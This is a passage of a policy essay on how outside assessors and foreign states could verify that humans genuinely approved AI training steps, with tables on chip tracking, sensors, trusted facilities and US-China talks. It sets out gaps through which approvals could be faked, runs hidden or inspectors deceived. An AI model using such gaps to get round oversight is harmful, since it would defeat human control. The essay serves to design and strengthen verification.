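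Giving assessors more access has led to more redaction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its study of Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help competitors speed up too, worsening the risk METR was worried about.

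That argument is much weaker for findings about approval. A competitor would learn nothing about how to train a model from a finding such as "Nine of 50 signers could not explain the change they had signed." The assessor might have to leave out what the changes were, but could publish the count, the method and how the assessor chose the 50 signers.

Access helps outsiders correct a company's account. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but said the report's evidence was not enough to show this. In November, after seeing a private version of the next report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's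 Risk Report*, 2026).

### Staff as witnesses

Insiders were the first to notice four of the eight lapses described earlier, so it matters that assessors can talk to staff. The researcher who approved run 417 knows whether they read the proposal, and their colleagues may know whether anyone was reading proposals that week. But people are less likely to talk candidly if their employer chose the interviewees and knows who they are.

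Apollo's terms also restrict how it can use a candid answer. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo, "I signed forty of these on Friday and read two." Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not that it concerned approvals signed unread. The logs might provide the other evidence Apollo needs, since they would show forty signatures in one day.

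The rule has a sensible purpose, which is to let the company correct employees' mistakes. A better arrangement would give OpenAI a fixed time to dispute the statement, after which Apollo could publish both versions.

Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report concerns outside the company, but California's are not written to protect reports to assessors such as Apollo. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A researcher who improves programming rewards may not have one of the protected jobs. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report a suspected breach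 of the law, but signing a proposal unread breaks no law unless the company's framework forbids it. The EU also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but the report must likewise concern a breach.

The question has become more pressing because OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio.

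The order of events doesn't prove why OpenAI dismissed them, and a dismissed employee has reasons to think badly of the company. But even without proof of the motive, colleagues may become more cautious about speaking to an assessor. Assessors could partly make up for this by also asking to interview former employees, as the FDA asked Tentamus to arrange after finding the laboratory's records unreliable. Confidentiality agreements could still limit what former employees say, unless the company waives them.

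### The four-part claim under the November terms

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes taking a developer's safety claims and trying to verify or falsify each one. This method suits the approval rule well because the company's claim already has four parts that an assessor could test separately. Apollo warns that assessments may accomplish little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions.

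Suppose OpenAI had made that claim and the assessors were allowed to examine run 417. The table applies the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have made public.

| Part of the claim | What an assessor could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The list of steps is complete | Check that the run in view is on the list | Could find an omission by luck; cannot rule out others |
| A named person approved each step | Ask for the approval among the run's documents | Possible for that run if OpenAI supplies the record |
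| Approval came before the step | Compare the approval with the code history and training data | Possible for that run, but mostly on OpenAI's own clocks |
| Each approval was substantive | Interview the signer, if OpenAI allows it, and compare the proposal with the raw results | Could expose a careless approval; could rarely confirm a careful one |

The terms of outside assessors' access are weakest for checking that no steps are missing from the record. Apollo and METR see selected models and runs, but finding missing steps requires starting from everything the chips did. OpenAI could help by giving one assessor the scheduler's full record of jobs, with project names removed. Even that record may have gaps, since Charnock and colleagues cite an earlier METR finding that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal compute use.

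Evidence about a single approval may also be split between assessors. METR can sample the answers a model gave during training, so it could notice faked answers becoming more common under the new reward. If Von Arx is right that only two of the four organisations can speak to staff, and METR isn't one of them, METR could not ask the researcher whether they had expected the increase. Apollo could ask only if run 417 fell within its agreed scope and the researcher was on OpenAI's list.

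Apollo Research has separately argued for assessments of whole training runs, which would cover the checkpoints, the reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Adding approvals to such an assessment would take little extra access. For run 417, the assessor would need the signed proposal, the scheduler's entry, the raw metrics from the morning trial, and an hour with the researcher, who would not be told beforehand which run the questions were about.

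## What could a foreign state confirm?

Apollo Research is inside OpenAI because OpenAI invited it, and California could serve a subpoena because OpenAI does business there. A Chinese official who wanted to check run 417 at an American company would have no invitation and no court to enforce a request for documents. An American official would face the same obstacles in China.

The records are also more sensitive in foreign hands, because the file that shows what the researcher approved would also show a rival state's intelligence services how the company trains its models. The host government may also want to keep a breach secret. A government that thinks it is in a race could classify the records, tell staff what to answer, or run the project itself. Baker and colleagues plan for a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all work with their government to deceive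 the inspector.

### British fuel for a Japanese reactor

In 1999 a Japanese power company, Kansai Electric, had to decide whether to trust quality records from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a company owned by the British government. BNFL was making MOX fuel, small pellets of mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, at Sellafield for Kansai Electric's Takahama reactors. A laser automatically measured the diameter of every pellet. Workers were supposed to measure a sample again by hand, but some copied the figures from earlier batches.

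BNFL's quality staff noticed in August 1999 that the figures for some batches were suspiciously similar. The Independent, a British newspaper, made the story public in September, when the first load of fuel was already at sea. BNFL said that load was unaffected, and Kansai Electric investigated and at first agreed. Campaigners in Japan studied figures that Kansai Electric had released and argued that those for some of the delivered batches looked false too. In December BNFL admitted that the delivered fuel was affected, and Kansai Electric refused to use it. The fuel went back to Britain in 2002.

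Kansai Electric couldn't easily measure the pellets again, because BNFL had sealed them inside metal rods. But it could compare one batch's figures with another's, which is how BNFL's staff had found the copying. A foreign state couldn't make such a comparison with the entry for run 417 alone, but if it held a quarter's approval log, it could look for similar patterns, such as review comments repeated word for word.

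Britain's nuclear inspectorate published a critical report in February 2000 that traced the falsification back to 1996, even though the British government owned the company. So a host government's interest in hiding a breach doesn't always prevent disclosure. But the inspectorate was independent, and the press had already reported the story. An AI project that a security ministry ran in secret would probably have no independent inspector and no press coverage.

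The inspectorate also judged the fuel safe. The workers had been repeating by hand a check that a machine had already made, so the second check probably seemed pointless to them. A researcher who has to approve a change after it has passed every automatic test could easily feel the same.

### Looking for what a state did not declare

BNFL's false figures were for fuel that everyone knew about, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned in Iraq that a state can keep accurate accounts of its declared nuclear material and still hide a weapons programme. Until 1991 its inspectors concentrated on declared material, which they measured, sealed, filmed and compared with the state's accounts. After the Gulf War they found that Iraq had been secretly working on enriching uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site where they had regularly checked declared material.

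In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. A state that accepts it declares much more about its nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of related equipment. Inspectors can visit some places at short notice even if the state has declared no nuclear material there. They can also wipe surfaces to check for uranium particles, which work with uranium tends to leave behind and which are hard to clean away.

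A check on AI approvals would also have to look for steps missing from the list, not just read the list. But a training run that a company has deleted from its records leaves no residue for inspectors to wipe off a surface. The run did need chips, so Baker and colleagues base their scheme on accounting for chips, which are specialised and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms fit on a few disks. They add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself.

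### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible verification tools into six layers. Each could in principle check compliance with an agreement by itself, so a state could combine several in case one failed.

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code and data that differ from what the company declared | On sale, but probably not robust against a state | May mean replacing millions of chips |
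| Taps on the links between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared job | Needs development | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Chip use that the declared jobs don't explain | Needs development | Up to one sensor per chip, plus trusted computers to analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know and will report | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
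| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start soon | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | Already in use | Hostile, and hard for third countries to check |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers, because a state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. Finding a building also reveals little about what its chips are doing.

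*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also favours tracking chips over searching for buildings. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track chips from there, or from a first count at known sites. Visits, counts and security cameras could begin immediately if governments agreed. Later, a chip's location could be estimated from how quickly it answers servers around the world, since signals take longer to travel further. Inspectors would not need to visit, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers.

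Scher and Thiergart think most of the other tools need years of research. Their main reason for optimism is that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. This is sensible, but it replaces an engineering problem with a political one, and they assume that governments badly want an agreement.

Nearly all these tools are designed to establish how much computing a company did, and on what. Baker and colleagues include approval in one example of a possible breach, in which a developer openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that it "lacked a required approval". The technical layers in their framework can check compliance with a rule only if it concerns measurable properties of models, data or code. A machine can therefore check the researcher's signature on the hash of run 417's configuration, but not whether the researcher understood the reward.

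The scheme covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Run 417 used 4,000 chips for six days, a fifteenth of the computation the same chips would do in three months, so an agreement of that kind might also not cover it.

### With no access

Suppose the foreign state can only observe the site from outside. If each of the company's 200,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site uses 280 megawatts, and run 417 uses 5.6 of those. If the researcher had refused to approve the run, its chips would have been used for something else, so the site would have looked much the same from space and its total electricity use would barely have changed.

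The state could still learn something from the press, from defectors or by spying. An intercepted message could show that an approval was only nominal, but the state might not want to reveal how it got the message, and the company could call it a forgery. Failing to find such a message would not show that the approvals were sound.

The company could help by publishing the hashes of its approval log, as in the improved version of run 417. A foreign state couldn't use them at first, but if the two governments agreed on inspections three years later, inspectors could check the old entries against them. It would be worth publishing the hashes before any agreement exists, because nobody can add them afterwards.

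At this level, a foreign state cannot confirm any of the four parts of the company's claim, though it might occasionally disprove one by luck.

### With inspectors in the data centres

Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and sensors, and compare the readings with the jobs the company declares. Baker and colleagues describe signs that would suggest hidden work, such as declared jobs that run more slowly than they should or chips that draw more power than those jobs need. A company with 200,000 chips might need a sensor for each one. Using one sensor for each rack of 72 chips would cut the number to about 2,800, but with larger measurement errors.

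This gives a rough test of whether the list of steps is complete. Inspectors would probably detect a hidden run that used a tenth of the site's capacity for a month, but they would probably miss one the size of run 417 unless they looked at shorter periods or single racks. The test wouldn't detect chips at an undeclared site, so tracking chips from the factory matters.

Sensors could help more with the order of events. The original log was weak because the company controlled both clocks. If the inspectors' own sensors show the 4,000 chips switching to a new job at 14:10, and a public hash shows that the signed approval existed at 14:03, neither time depends on the company. The inspectors would still need evidence that the new job was run 417.

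The approver's identity is harder to confirm, because the foreign state has to take the host's word for whose key signed. Inspectors could ask to meet the researcher and watch them sign a fresh random number with their own device. This would show that the person in the room has the key that day, but they may have borrowed it, and a government can issue someone a false identity.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes give the most direct evidence of whether the researcher examined the change. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. For run 417, an inspector could show the researcher the statement "the approver examined this change and understood it" and ask privately whether it is true, which no sensor could determine.

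But such programmes work best against secrets that many people share. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google 1,254 to Gemini, so many people would have to keep quiet to hide a whole model. However, the researcher who signed the approval for run 417 without reading it may be the only person who knows. Admitting this to a foreign inspector would be a far bigger step than telling a colleague, and in some countries their government might treat it as treason. Baker and colleagues also warn that there will be fewer people to ask as AI takes over more of the work. This may leave the fewest witnesses at the most automated companies, where human approval matters most.

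Inspectors' movements would be restricted. In nuclear arms control, the host's officials accompany them at all times, which protects secrets but also discourages anyone from talking to the inspectors.

### With a jointly trusted facility

The company will not send its training code to a foreign government, but it might put the code in a room where the two governments watch each other. Baker and colleagues call the computers in such a room a trusted cluster. It could check the approval records as follows:

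1. The foreign state supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust their results.
2. The host state controls the area around them. It searches people who leave, blocks radio signals and limits how much information comes out.
3. The company loads its approval log, scheduler records and configurations for the quarter, along with the checkpoints for runs that the foreign state has picked.
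4. A program that both sides have read checks each signature, compares the log with the hashes published earlier, and repeats sampled hours of training.
5. The foreign state gets only the answers, such as "400 steps declared, 400 signed, 2 started early".

A yes or no for each of 400 steps takes only 400 bits, or 50 bytes, so the host could be fairly sure that nobody was carrying the weights out.

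This would establish whether approval came before launch for nearly every run in the log, and would show that a registered key had signed for each one. With the sensor readings, the program could also better test whether the log was complete, by comparing the computing that the declared jobs needed with what the chips did. Small jobs and changes to tools or instructions could still go unnoticed.

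The program could test the quality of an approval only indirectly, by reporting how many proposals claimed a larger gain than their raw metrics showed. To go further, someone would have to question the researcher inside the room. Scher and Thiergart consider using an AI system that both sides trust for such sensitive checks, since its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Such a system might one day conduct a comprehension audit and report only whether the researcher passed. Both governments would then have to trust the AI system, which may be harder than trusting a researcher.

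If the program reported two early starts, the foreign state would still have to decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses, from asking for an explanation, to investigating more closely, to demanding that the company switch off some of its chips. Two runs that started a few minutes early should probably prompt only a request for an explanation.

| Part of the claim | No access | Inspected data centres | Jointly trusted facility |
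|---|---|---|---|
| The list of steps is complete | Only a leak could disprove it | Large omissions would probably show | Smaller omissions might show; changes that need few chips would not |
| A named person approved each step | No test | Signatures, if the company shares them; meetings with signers | Every signature in the log; whose key it was still depends on the host |
| Approval came before the step | No test | Possible for sampled runs | Possible for nearly every logged run |
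| Each approval was substantive | No test, short of spying | Interviews might expose some that were not | Mismatches with the data would show; careful reading would not |

Nobody has built a facility like this for AI, and research funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 for devices that attach to AI chips and guarantee what they run, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work.

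### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have announced nothing that would give either country the second or third level of access. A meeting between their presidents in San Francisco in November 2023 led to the first round of official talks on AI in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. They announced a new dialogue during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November.

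ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of their cooperation on AI, which cover risks, benefits and incidents but not inspections or verification. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date for the two countries' communication channel for AI incidents and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would share.

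Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. The same is true of approvals, because neither government can vouch to the other for records it doesn't collect.

In November the discussion came closer to the subject of human approval. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed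 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. As with the Beijing rule, the question is whether a person really made the decision. The answer would be in military records, which are even harder for a foreigner to see than a company's.

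There is some common ground. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a September 2026 document from TC260, China's main standards body for AI security, which says AI has shown a trend towards "recursive self-improvement". The document calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology could escape human control. MIRI collected the statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection is one-sided, and a warning in a standards document is a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors.

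The obstacles are at least as visible. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent also said that China was buying few of the American chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own. If China succeeds, inspectors who track chips from the factory would need access to Chinese factories too.

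Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings between technical experts rather than negotiations in which each side trades concessions. These meetings wouldn't produce inspections soon, but the experts could agree on a common format for a signed approval, or test a trusted facility on an old model that neither side minds exposing.

### Rules that are easier to check

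Two governments that can't verify approvals might instead agree on another way to slow AI self-improvement that is easier to verify. The simplest is a limit on how many AI chips a company or country may own. Baker and colleagues point out that this limit removes most of the verification problem, because inspectors need only count the declared chips and look for hidden ones. They don't have to know what any chip is doing, so the company's code, data and approval log can stay private.

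Scher and Thiergart discuss two more direct limits on training. The first caps the computing that goes into a single model. Inspectors would check this by showing that the chips had too few spare hours for a larger run. The second limits the connections between chips. If groups of 128 chips can communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, they can still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data. But the groups can't efficiently train a large model together, because training has to move far more data. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

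A chip cap could also improve approvals. A company with fewer chips starts fewer large runs, so its researchers have fewer proposals to sign and more time for each.

None of these limits requires a person to approve anything. A company under the cap could let its agents rewrite the training recipe every night and still pass every inspection. Run 417 used 2 per cent of the invented company's chips, so a cap would have to be extremely tight to prevent it. Improving agents' tools and instructions takes almost no chips.

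Caps on computing also weaken as training methods improve. If training became twice as efficient every year, the same chips would do eight times as much after three years. Baker and colleagues doubt that a fixed limit on computing can hold back a given capability indefinitely. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would also restrict harmless uses, such as medical research, and give each side a new reason to cheat. Scher and Thiergart add that companies can spread training over many sites of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites.

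A mandatory delay comes closer to the purpose of approval. Suppose a company had to publish the hash of each proposed change and wait seven days before training with it. The training code would then have to use a random number that a neutral body published on the seventh day. By repeating the first hour of the run in the trusted facility, a foreign state could check that the company had waited, without needing to know who had approved the change.

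The delay would slow development a lot. If each six-day run builds on the one before, a company can finish 15 in a 90-day quarter, but only six if it has to wait a week before each. Companies would try to avoid this by publishing hashes for hundreds of possible changes on the first day and choosing among them later. The rule could limit how many proposals a company may have waiting, but the company would then have to choose which changes to put forward, and it could leave that choice to an AI agent.

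An earlier proposal would make companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. That wait is harder to verify from abroad than a wait before training, because a few dozen researchers can use a model on a small number of chips, and sensors would have trouble telling their work apart from other uses.
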